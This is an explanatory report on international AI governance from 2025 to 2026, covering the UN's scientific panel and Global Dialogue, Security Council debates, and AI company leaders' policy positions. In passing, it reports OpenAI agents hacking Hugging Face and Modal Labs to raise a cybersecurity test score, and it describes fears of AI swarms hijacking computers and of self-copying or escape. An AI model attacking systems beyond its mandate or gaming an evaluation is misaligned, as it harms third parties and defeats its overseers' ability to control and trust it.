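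Joining WAICO does not commit a country to siding with China, however. Members give up little and can still buy American systems or sign Western agreements. Georgia, for example, had already signed the Council of Europe's treaty. Some African governments are wary of depending on any foreign supplier. Somalia's president warned the Security Council of "digital colonialism" and wanted Africa to develop its own technology. That concern applies to Chinese data centres as much as American ones. Singapore, which had led joint tests in the international network of AI safety institutes, was considering an invitation to join WAICO in September 2026.

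## What did the UN set up, and what did developing countries want from it?

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 experts to report on what AI can do and how it is affecting people. It also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting where governments discuss how to respond. Neither body can make rules. Developing countries, which hold most of the Assembly's votes, supported both largely because they wanted computing power, skills and money. The resolution put computing power and skills on the agenda but provided no new money.

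### The panel and the Dialogue

The terms are in resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Secretary-General issues an open call for candidates and recommends 40, whom the Assembly appoints for three years. Members serve as individuals and do not represent their governments. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot join. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could affect their independence.

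The nationality limit means that the United States and China, which have about 90% of the computing power in the world's largest AI clusters, can supply at most four members between them. This protects the panel from capture by either country, but may leave it short of people with firsthand experience of frontier AI development. Scientists of other nationalities can still bring that experience if they have worked in California or Beijing.

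The panel must produce one summary report a year and can add shorter briefs on subjects it chooses. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, the panel could describe what happened in countries that required safety tests before a model's release, but it could not advise other countries to do the same. It summarises existing research, and the resolution gives it no right to examine a company's models or data.

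The Dialogue lasts up to two days a year and alternates between Geneva and New York. Governments attend, along with companies, researchers and campaign groups. The agenda covers safe and trustworthy systems, gaps in capacity, social and economic effects, the compatibility of national rules, human rights, human oversight, and open-source AI. Loss of control is not listed, though a government could raise it under safety. At the end of each session, two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, issue a summary.

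Both bodies cover only non-military AI. They rely on existing UN staff and budgets, plus voluntary donations that the UN must make public. The Assembly can decide whether to continue them when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in 2027.

### What the negotiators gave up

Costa Rica and Spain led eight months of negotiations. The main dispute was whether governments or scientists should control the panel. Many Western states wanted independent experts chosen on merit, according to CSIS, while many developing countries put state sovereignty first.

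The Group of 77 (G77) is a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that usually speaks together with China at the UN. In February 2025 it asked for a structure "akin to the IPCC", the UN's climate panel (Group of 77, 2025). Governments would sit in a plenary and elect a bureau to run the new panel, and independent scientists would write the reports. The G77 also wanted the panel to commission studies where research on developing countries was missing.

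The design then changed from draft to draft. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes the March version, in which the Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts and the Assembly would elect a 40-member advisory committee. By May there was a single panel of 40. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* explains that an independent committee would choose the panel's members, and that governments would discuss its work twice a year in a new "Plenary on AI". The June draft dropped the selection committee and the plenary.

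The June draft had little support. Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation, called it a "clear regression" in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), because it gave states more influence over appointments and outside groups less. The G77 would not support it either, but for nearly the opposite reason: the group wanted governments at the centre.

The final text is a compromise between these positions. Governments can nominate candidates, and the Secretary-General must give their nominations "due consideration". The cap on members from one country was a late addition. In return, the scientists write and publish their reports without needing governments to approve the wording. The rule on conflicts of interest is also stricter than in the June draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), which only encouraged candidates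 to disclose such conflicts.

The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the starting point in February, proposed that the panel scan for future developments, give "early warnings" about fast-moving technologies, and start research on gaps in capacity. The panel's final terms include none of these useful powers. A yearly report is a poor substitute for a warning system in a field that changes every month, although the panel could use one of its short briefs as a warning if its members agreed quickly enough.

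Supporters of a negotiated agreement lost more. Under the May draft, the Assembly would have adopted a declaration on AI governance. The United Nations draft of 17 July still provided for "intergovernmental negotiations" on one. The two lead negotiators, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), put that draft under a silence procedure, meaning it would count as agreed unless someone objected by 1 p.m. the next day. Someone presumably did, because a fifth revision followed on 1 August. Under the final text, the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue will only hold "consultations" to agree on "common understandings".

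A declaration would not have been binding either, but governments would have had to negotiate its wording, and critics could have held them to it afterwards.

The G77 wanted a clear outcome for the Dialogue and a panel that ran fellowships or training programmes, but got neither. It did get a fuller passage on capacity, which the June draft had covered in two words. The passage now mentions access to AI applications and high-performance computing. The Group of 77 (2025) joined the consensus but warned that its flexibility was not "a willingness to compromise on our core priorities".

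The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, so the United States let it pass. A wish to avoid isolation doesn't fully explain this, because that same morning the country cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

Six months later the United States demanded a vote on the panel's members. Its delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly appointed the 40 members by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

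### The Security Council debate of September 2025

South Korea held the presidency of the Security Council in September 2025 and used it to call an open debate on AI, a format for speeches rather than decisions. Guterres set out four priorities on 24 September:

- human control over the use of force, including a ban on autonomous weapons that operate without it;
- coherent global regulation, with clear rules for military AI;
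- protection against AI-generated deception in conflicts, such as deepfakes aimed at peace talks or aid deliveries;
- closing the gap in AI capacity between countries, partly through voluntary funding.

President Lee Jae-myung of South Korea repeated the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of today's AI to a cute tiger cub that may grow up to eat its owner. Lee thought reversing technological progress was neither possible nor realistic. He wanted countries to compete for their national interests while cooperating for the benefit of humankind. This gives little guidance when the two goals conflict, as they do when a safety test would make a country lose its lead.

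David Lammy, Britain's deputy prime minister, warned that superintelligence was "on the horizon" and that AI could bring new chemical and biological weapons and wars started by miscalculation. Britain had found the Paris statement lacking on such security questions, but Lammy proposed few binding measures. He called for "resilience", meaning that societies should learn to use AI safely, and pointed to Britain's AI Security Institute and its support for the International AI Safety Report.

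Others wanted rules. Guatemala suggested that the Council consider red lines, and António Costa, president of the European Council, asked for international efforts as ambitious as the EU's AI Act. China wanted the UN to play the central role and, according to the UN transcript, Belarus endorsed China's proposed AI organisation. The United States rejected centralised international control outright.

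Russia complained that the West was overrepresented on the Council, but its delegate welcomed the UN's new panel and Dialogue. He said an AI race without enough attention to safety could endanger humanity's future. He objected to using the Council as a forum for AI, and to the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits because they left most countries out. That criticism fits Bletchley much better than Paris, which was a far larger summit.

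Among the major powers that spoke, only the United States opposed a UN role in governing AI. The others did not agree on what the UN should do.

### Why developing countries put access first

African speakers connected AI to their own history. Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Timothy Kabba, recalled that advances in shipping had carried Africans into slavery and that gunpowder had later killed them in large numbers. He feared that a few countries and companies would again hold power over everyone else, and wanted a global framework to limit that power. Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, refused to let Africa become a "lab rat" for testing AI, especially in the military.

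Attaf also said that internet coverage in Africa was 38%, against a world average above 68%. Only 10 of the African Union's 55 members had the information technology regulations they needed, according to the United Nations transcript.

That last figure supports the strongest argument for putting capacity first. A country with no regulator, no testers and no relevant law cannot enforce a safety rule, even if it has agreed to it. Similarly, a government whose hospitals depend on a foreign model has little bargaining power if the supplier withdraws it, as Anthropic had to withdraw two models in June 2026.

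Some of the need is technical. Yejin Choi, a Stanford computer scientist who briefed the Council, said leading models perform worse in many languages other than English, and that developers cannot fix this just by patching gaps afterwards. She wanted public money for smaller models that learn from less data, which more countries could afford to build.

A new data centre or a farming app, however, does nothing to make a frontier model safer, and a country without frontier developers would still suffer if someone used AI to start a pandemic. Countries with weak health systems would probably suffer most. The G77 might reply that its members have almost no influence over the companies that build frontier models, while they can hope to get training and finance through the UN. That is a reasonable way to choose priorities, but it leaves the extreme risks to the few governments with authority over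 the developers.

The G77 held the same position after the resolution passed. At the Dialogue's launch on 25 September 2025, the Group of 77 (2025) asked for affordable finance, technology transfer and fair access to data. Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's president, agreed with the G77 about the problem, saying at the launch that most of the world was "left on the sidelines" (*Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*, 2025). The United States stayed away from the launch, but Microsoft and Meta took part.

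### Autonomous weapons and nuclear command

Because the panel and Dialogue exclude military AI, governments discuss it elsewhere. The main talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, take place in an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group decides by consensus, so any one government can block a treaty. Russia wanted the subject to stay there, although its delegate admitted that the specialised bodies had not yet agreed even on terminology.

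Guterres asked for a legally binding ban by 2026, and Portugal explicitly backed a treaty. France agreed that no machine should make a life-or-death decision without human control, but expected the expert group's work to continue beyond 2026. Guterres was still calling for controls in July of that year.

Armies are already using such technology, which makes a ban harder to negotiate. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said that in current wars "human fingers even today are often not on the triggers", because armies face so many targets at once. Pakistan's defence minister said the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025 was the first in which one nuclear-armed state used autonomous loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) against another. He argued that AI gives leaders less time to prevent escalation. Ukraine wants global rules for AI in weapons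 but also relies on AI to defend itself, so it would be unlikely to accept limits that Russia could ignore.

In late 2025 the General Assembly separately adopted a resolution on the risks of building AI into nuclear command and control. It passed by a large majority, but the United States and Russia, which own most of the world's nuclear warheads, voted against it. Guterres had told the Council that humans must make any decision to use such weapons. The vote shows that the two countries did not want the Assembly involved in how they run their arsenals, but not that either wants a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

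### The panel's first report

The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate. The panel had only a few months between its appointment in February 2026 and the first Dialogue in July. Its members wrote the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) in about six weeks and released it on 1 July. They plan a full report for 2027.

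Much of the panel's work resembles the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs. The members found that the ability of AI agents to complete software tasks was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control them lagged behind. Ressa said that top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts designed to be too hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The panel also documented links between flattering chatbots and severe harm to users' mental health.

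The panel concluded that the AI divide comes from unequal access to AI and unequal ability to influence how it develops. That ability depends on infrastructure, talent and capable public institutions. The G77 welcomed this as scientific support for what it had long been saying.

Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She explained that 40 people from 37 countries had to agree on every finding, so the text moved towards the centre and the most contested claims needed the most evidence. This makes the warnings harder to dismiss as alarmism, but a government preparing for the worst case would have to look beyond the report.

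The panel made no policy recommendations, as its mandate requires. Journalists pressed the co-chairs on this at the launch, and one asked why they had not proposed an international body to examine models before release, just after Washington had allowed Anthropic's withdrawn models to return. Bengio replied that recommendations would make the panel's work "very politicized" and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa said that leaving them out made the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila", according to the United Nations transcript, and that prescriptions would come in Geneva the following week.

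Bengio's reason is good, especially since the country with the most computing power has already voted against the panel. Ressa's answer is weaker, because the Dialogue cannot prescribe anything either. It can discuss a proposal for an international testing body, but no part of the new UN system is responsible for writing that proposal.

### Is the panel independent?

Doubts about the panel's independence arose before it had published anything. Ukraine abstained on the appointments because of a Russian nominee who, its delegate said, had close links to Russian institutions and helped manage a state-owned bank. Britain voted for the appointments but urged the panel's members to publish their rules for drafting reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

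A week after the preliminary report appeared, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three co-authors argued in Tech Policy Press that it "does not establish its independence". Co-chairs Ressa and Bengio had already given a general defence at the launch, where Ressa stressed the members' commitment to facts and Bengio stressed their refusal to recommend policies. That defence is incomplete, because a member with a conflict of interest could influence which facts the report emphasises without recommending any policies.

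The resolution requires members to keep their disclosures up to date but does not require the UN to publish them, and it does not specify who decides when a conflict is serious enough to exclude a member. Publishing the disclosures and the drafting rules would address most of this criticism with little effort. Because of Bengio's two roles, agreement between the UN report and the International AI Safety Report does not amount to two fully independent findings.

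### The Geneva session

The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with all 193 UN members invited to take part alongside companies and researchers. The organisers had consulted for six months beforehand and received more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first. Most other groups ranked safety first.

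This probably reflects the UN's membership as much as any general indifference to safety among governments. Developing countries are a large majority of its members, and many have no frontier developer to regulate. The result still affects what the Dialogue is likely to do, because governments will decide its future in 2027.

In Geneva the Group of 77 (2026) called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". It asked for working finance schemes, a Dialogue that arranges practical cooperation, better coordination among UN agencies, and permanent capacity building instead of isolated training courses. It agreed that safety and human oversight matter but wanted "concrete support" so that every country could put them into practice.

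The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. Guterres proposed a pledge on child safety and asked that all AI data centres run on renewable energy by 2030. At the report's launch, he had told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). Experts convened by Tanner and colleagues later that month were mildly positive. Several saw Geneva as a partial success, and more than one thought it gave developing countries their first real chance to influence AI governance. Others found the discussion too abstract.

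### Can a panel without power change anything?

The climate panel, the IPCC, shows that scientists without legal authority can have a lot of influence. It published its first assessment in 1990, and governments signed the UN climate convention two years later. But it differs from the AI panel in several ways that limit the comparison.

| Feature | Climate panel | AI panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 195 governments, with scientists as authors | 40 individuals |
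| Who chooses the scientists | A bureau that governments elect | The Secretary-General proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Who approves the main summary | Governments, line by line | The panel's members |
| Timing | A full assessment every five to seven years or so | A report every year |
| Policy recommendations | None | None |
| Where governments use the findings | Negotiations under a climate treaty | A two-day Dialogue that cannot adopt binding rules |

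Line-by-line approval is slow, and it lets oil producers and others argue for weaker wording. Its great advantage is that a government that has approved a finding cannot easily deny it later in negotiations. The G77 asked for something similar when it proposed a plenary of governments. The AI panel gave up that advantage for speed, which seems the right choice for this technology, because a report that took six years would describe models nobody used any more. But the United States voted against the panel, so it can ignore the panel's findings without contradicting itself.

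The evidence is also harder to obtain. Scientists in any country can measure temperatures or carbon dioxide, but much of what matters about frontier AI happens inside a few companies. Experts at Tanner and colleagues' meeting complained that outsiders could see little of how companies reduce risks internally, beyond the documents they choose to publish. Unless a government makes companies disclose more, the panel will depend on them to volunteer some of its most important facts.

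The largest difference from the climate panel is that the AI panel's findings don't feed into a treaty. Climate negotiators work under a treaty, meet every year and can adopt new commitments, yet global emissions kept rising for decades after the first climate assessment. It would therefore be unrealistic to expect the AI panel to restrain a frontier developer directly.

The panel can do more modest things well. Countries without their own AI safety institute now have a free and broadly trusted account of the risks, written partly by people from countries like theirs. The panel could also help governments compare rules without telling them which to adopt. One of its planned briefs will examine how well different governance instruments work. If the brief appears before the Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027, governments will have that evidence when they start consultations on their "common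 understandings".

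## What did the heads of the AI companies ask for?

In 2025 the heads of the leading AI companies mostly asked for light national rules. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted laws requiring developers to publish their safety plans. Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had asked Congress for a licensing agency in 2023, wanted a single permissive federal standard. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was unusual in proposing new international bodies. By September 2026 Altman and Amodei were asking the UN Security Council for global standards, two months after OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked other companies.

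### Amodei: published safety plans and chip controls

After the Paris summit in February 2025, Anthropic published a statement in which Amodei predicted AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. He wanted governments to "enforce the transparency" of the safety plans that sixteen companies had promised in Seoul to write, and to help measure the risks of cyberattacks, weapons and AI acting on its own, partly through outside evaluators. He also wanted democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states by controlling the supply of chips and chipmaking equipment.

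Each country's government would enforce the disclosure rule on developers in that country. The rule would set no minimum level of safety, so a company could comply by publishing a weak plan and following it. Any pressure to do better would have to come from customers, journalists or rivals.

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained why he had asked for so little. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly how the dangers would appear or how best to test for them, so a detailed law might have demanded useless work and missed the real risks. Anthropic had run into this problem with its own safety policy. Amodei warned that when requirements are fixed, the ones that matter very little can end up taking 95% of the compliance effort. He also conceded that transparency laws and chip controls were "not enough" but had "felt like all that was possible". His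 2025 position was therefore partly a judgement about what legislators would accept.

Amodei opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws that Congress considered in mid-2025, because it offered no federal rule in their place. The Senate voted the ban down 99 to 1. Anthropic then supported California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. Amodei said in a statement that October that he still preferred a uniform federal standard, but that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress.

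Amodei's position on chips was much stricter. He argued that filling Chinese data centres with American chips was a greater threat to the American lead than any state law. Chip controls would bind chipmakers rather than AI developers, and the US government would enforce them. Amodei pointed out that Anthropic gave up revenue by refusing to sell its services to companies under Chinese control. But chip controls also benefit Anthropic by holding back its Chinese competitors.

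### Altman before the Senate in 2023 and 2025

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would create an agency to license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to take the licence away. He also proposed safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and audits by independent experts. Six days later he and two other founders of OpenAI called for an international body to inspect work on superintelligence.

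Altman testified again on 8 May 2025, this time to the Senate Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be if America followed the EU and created a heavy-handed prior approval process. Altman said it would be "disastrous". He wanted a light federal framework, and thought it would be very hard for OpenAI to comply with 50 different sets of state rules.

OpenAI had taken a similar position in March 2025, in its submission to the White House for the AI Action Plan. It proposed that developers cooperate voluntarily with the federal government and get relief from state laws in return. It also asked for export policies that would spread American AI abroad, and for the freedom to keep training models on copyrighted material. Under this plan, safety duties would have been optional for companies, and states would have lost much of their power to regulate AI.

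In *AI progress and recommendations*, published in November 2025, OpenAI said that AI of roughly the current strength should spread with few new burdens, but doubted that ordinary regulation would be enough for superintelligence. It wanted the leading developers to agree on shared safety principles and to work closely with several governments and their safety institutes, especially on bioterrorism and self-improving AI. It said no one should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them reliably. It also said the whole field might need to slow down, but did not propose an agency that could order a company to do so.

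### Why did OpenAI's position change?

Part of the contrast between Altman's positions in 2023 and 2025 comes from the different proposals he was discussing. The licence he proposed in 2023 was only for models above a threshold, and he wanted small companies left alone. In 2025 Cruz asked him, in loaded terms, about something much broader. Altman's defenders can therefore argue that his position barely changed. But a licence is a form of prior approval, and OpenAI's 2025 models were far closer to any sensible threshold than the ones he had discussed two years earlier. He did not offer the senators a narrower licence for the most dangerous models, though he could have.

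Competition with China is a more serious explanation for OpenAI's request for light regulation. OpenAI wrote its White House submission two months after DeepSeek released R1, and warned that the American lead was narrow. If a rival is only months behind, an approval process that takes months could let it catch up. But Amodei faced the same rival and responded by asking for tighter chip controls while supporting safety laws. R1 made light regulation more attractive to OpenAI but did not force the company to ask for it.

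A political explanation for Altman's change of position fits the timing well. The new administration disliked safety rules, and in January 2025 Altman had stood beside Trump to announce Stargate, a huge data-centre project that would benefit from federal goodwill. Like Altman, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had supported licensing in 2023 and stressed speed and exports at the 2025 hearing, which suggests that both companies faced the same pressure. But OpenAI had begun to resist specific rules before the election. In 2022 it told EU officials that its general-purpose models should not count as high-risk in themselves, Time reported in 2023. In August 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a Californian safety bill, and argued that such rules should be federal.

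OpenAI's market position may explain those earlier cases better. In May 2023 its GPT-4 model was clearly ahead, so a licence requirement would have done it little harm. By 2025 several companies were close behind, and a delay of a few months could lose OpenAI customers. It seems most likely that OpenAI supported licensing while it was a distant prospect, grew less keen as rules approached, and found after January 2025 that it could say so with little political risk. Nobody outside the company can separate these motives with confidence, because the commercial and political pressures grew together.

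Altman's later conduct suggests that evidence of danger mattered too. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it forced OpenAI to pause training. He then told a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development". Competition had not eased by then, but Washington had begun asking to see models before their release, so calling for restraint was also less risky than in 2025.

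### Hassabis and the other leaders

In early 2025 Hassabis suggested three connected institutions. The first would be a research centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, where many countries share machines. The second would monitor unsafe projects, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear material. The third, a sort of technical United Nations, would let many countries influence how people use the most advanced systems.

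The research centre would reduce racing the most, because countries that build a system together have less reason to hurry. It is also the hardest to set up, because either Google and its rivals would have to hand over their most valuable work, or governments would have to spend enough to overtake them.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta relied on the company's own judgement. In a public letter of July 2025, he promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone but accepted that it would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. A year earlier, he had argued that open models were safer because many people could examine them. According to CSIS, Meta encouraged other countries to follow the American AI Action Plan at the launch of the UN's Global Dialogue in September 2025. Smith spoke there about private investment in infrastructure for poorer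 countries, and neither company asked for a rule that would restrain it.

In August 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's consumer AI business, urged other developers not to build AI that seems conscious. In November he proposed a "humanist superintelligence" that would stay limited and under human control. Both were appeals for industry norms, which developers would have to enforce on themselves.

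In 2023, Elon Musk signed the open letter that called for a six-month pause and told senators that AI needed a "referee". In 2024 he supported SB 1047. In 2025 he worked for the Trump administration until May while running xAI. He kept warning that AI might destroy humanity, but did not propose a comparably specific rule.

In July 2025, Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, and other European business leaders asked the European Commission to postpone the AI Act's main remaining duties by two years.

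Leaders of Chinese developers said much less. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, made almost no public statements that year. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, gave a speech in September about reaching "artificial superintelligence", but it dealt mainly with investment and products. Chen Deli, a DeepSeek researcher, was more worried. He told a conference in Wuzhen in November that AI could take over most human work within two decades and that technology companies should help protect society. Chinese executives may leave questions of international rules to the state.

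| Leader | Main request in 2025 | Who would be bound | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Published safety plans; strict chip controls | The largest developers; chip sellers | National and state governments |
| Altman | One light federal standard; voluntary cooperation | Mainly the states, which would lose powers | The federal government |
| Hassabis | A shared research centre and a monitoring body | Developers of the most advanced AI in all member countries | New international bodies |
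| Zuckerberg | Room to release open models, with some caution | Meta | Meta |
| Smith | Investment, and wide use of American AI abroad | Nobody directly | Nobody |
| Suleyman | AI that stays limited and doesn't seem conscious | All developers | The developers themselves |
| Mensch | A two-year delay to the AI Act's main duties | The same companies as before, but later | The EU and its member states |

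### Do safety rules protect large companies?

In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. Vance had made a similar charge in Paris without naming Anthropic.

Amodei replied in his October statement that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption to protect start-ups. He also said that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers, so harming them made no sense.

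This answers Vance's point about small companies fairly well, but it is less helpful to developers of open-weight models, who have a separate complaint. These developers can no longer add safeguards or withdraw a model once its weights are public. A closed model might therefore pass a test because of its safeguards while an equally capable open-weight model failed. A rule that formally treats everyone alike would push the market towards companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

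Whether that is unfair depends on how dangerous the model is. If it could help someone make a biological weapon, regulators should care that the developer cannot recall it. For a model without such abilities, the same rule would burden open developers without protecting anyone.

The dispute sharpened in July 2026, when the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter asking Washington not to restrict open-weight AI. Google and OpenAI signed after first holding back, and Anthropic refused, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).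 Sacks again suggested that Anthropic was using safety to protect its business.

Amodei answered that Anthropic had "never advocated" a ban, and that open models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He admitted that a ban on Chinese models would shield Anthropic from competition, but thought it would do little for security because it would restrict law-abiding American businesses but probably not criminals or terrorists. He asked instead for tighter chip controls, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. According to Axios, he also rejected the letter's claim that open weights necessarily make AI safer.

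Each of these three policies could be justified on security grounds, but each would also disadvantage Anthropic's cheapest competitors, so it is difficult to infer motive from the proposals alone. Whether a company accepts rules that hurt it is a better indication. Amodei had already asked in June for a government power to block releases. That same month, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models, which showed how such a power could hurt the company.

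OpenAI's record also counts against the simplest version of the charge, that licensing mainly protects large companies. OpenAI was larger than ever in 2025, but it had stopped asking for licensing. It apparently thought that delays would hurt it more than keeping out rivals would help.

### From disclosure to tests, and the offer at Évian

By June 2026 Amodei thought that disclosure was no longer enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he cited the hacking abilities of Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview model, and compared frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify before they carry passengers. Amodei proposed that:

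- qualified outsiders test every model above a threshold of computing power for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers;
- the government be able to block or reverse a release if the tests show an unacceptable risk, with protections against political favouritism;
- developers secure their model weights and report serious incidents promptly.

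A government agency could do the testing itself or authorise and inspect private testers. Internationally, Amodei wanted democracies to form a coalition with compatible safety rules. Members would share advanced chips and deny them to adversaries, and other countries could join once they met the coalition's standards. This would give governments a strong reason to adopt the rules. It would also leave out China, at least at first, and Chinese developers are the most able to undercut the rules.

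Amodei, Altman, Hassabis, Mensch and Alexandr Wang of Meta met the G7 leaders on 17 June 2026 in Évian, France. Hassabis called for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies, according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). Amodei asked the governments to "resist the temptation to splinter". Altman told them, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine."

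In 2025, Hassabis imagined a body in which many countries would have a say, but he later narrowed the idea considerably, to a body led by the United States. Washington would accept this more easily, and the body would have authority where most frontier developers are. But other countries would have to trust standards shaped largely by the US government and American companies.

The companies also had a commercial reason to make the offer, since a single set of rules is cheaper to follow than many. Brookings accepts this as a legitimate concern but warns that purely technical standards would give "the appearance of accountability but without substance". For instance, an agreed test for help with biological weapons would not by itself stop a company from releasing a model that fails it. The article recommends that the G7 accept the offer, provided that civil society takes part and the standards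 are enforceable. It cites the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering and which can blacklist countries that ignore its standards. Google and Meta donate to Brookings, which says they do not influence its findings.

The money-laundering precedent is useful because it works without a world regulator. National banking authorities enforce the standards, and countries comply because they need access to the financial system. An AI version would similarly rely on countries' need for access to American and European markets and chips. It would also need the US government to enforce the standards against American companies.

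### The employees' letter and Amodei's slowdown

A week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading developers published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They said the companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that nobody could easily predict how much this would accelerate progress. They asked the US government to support international work on the methods and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026).

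The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures the next day and noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the text. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures by 2 August, including those of Ilya Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the letter as a request for tools to slow development if that ever becomes necessary. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which made it easier for the companies to endorse.

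On 12 September 2026, Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". In January, according to Puel's *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (2026), he had considered a slowdown fundamentally impossible because authoritarian states would carry on regardless.

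He had changed his mind because AI was speeding up the creation of its successors and because the OpenAI agents had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

He proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts, for example from METR, an American organisation that tests advanced models, would get access similar to an employee's. They would check safety practices and training methods and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately and asked governments to require it of others.
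- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because agreements between competitors are legally difficult.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify compliance.

Amodei also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. Studying them for safety, in his view, would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thought an extra year or two of safety research on current models could greatly reduce the danger.

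This is a good argument for slowing down now rather than earlier, but his January objection still applies. He wanted to gain the time without giving up the American lead, and Kimi K3 had just shown how small that lead could be. Delaying American models by a year or two might eliminate it unless China also slowed down or chip controls held back its developers. So his plan depends heavily on the third step, which he admitted might be much harder than the first.

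Altman, Musk and Hassabis quickly wrote that they agreed AI development needed to slow down, according to *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026). Their agreement committed them to very little. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models within two weeks.

### Altman and Amodei at the Security Council

Altman and Amodei both spoke at a Security Council meeting on AI that France convened on 23 September 2026. Altman warned, "We could lose control of the future to AI" (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). He asked for international standards, quick and accurate incident reports, and secure channels for governments and companies to share them. He also said that OpenAI did not believe it was trapped in a race, and that it had "unilaterally slowed down in the past" and would do so again (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on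 AI*, 2026).

Amodei suggested that governments begin with something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and finally create a global alert system. He also wanted common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, observes that a few well-funded companies could most easily comply with such a system of tests and verification.

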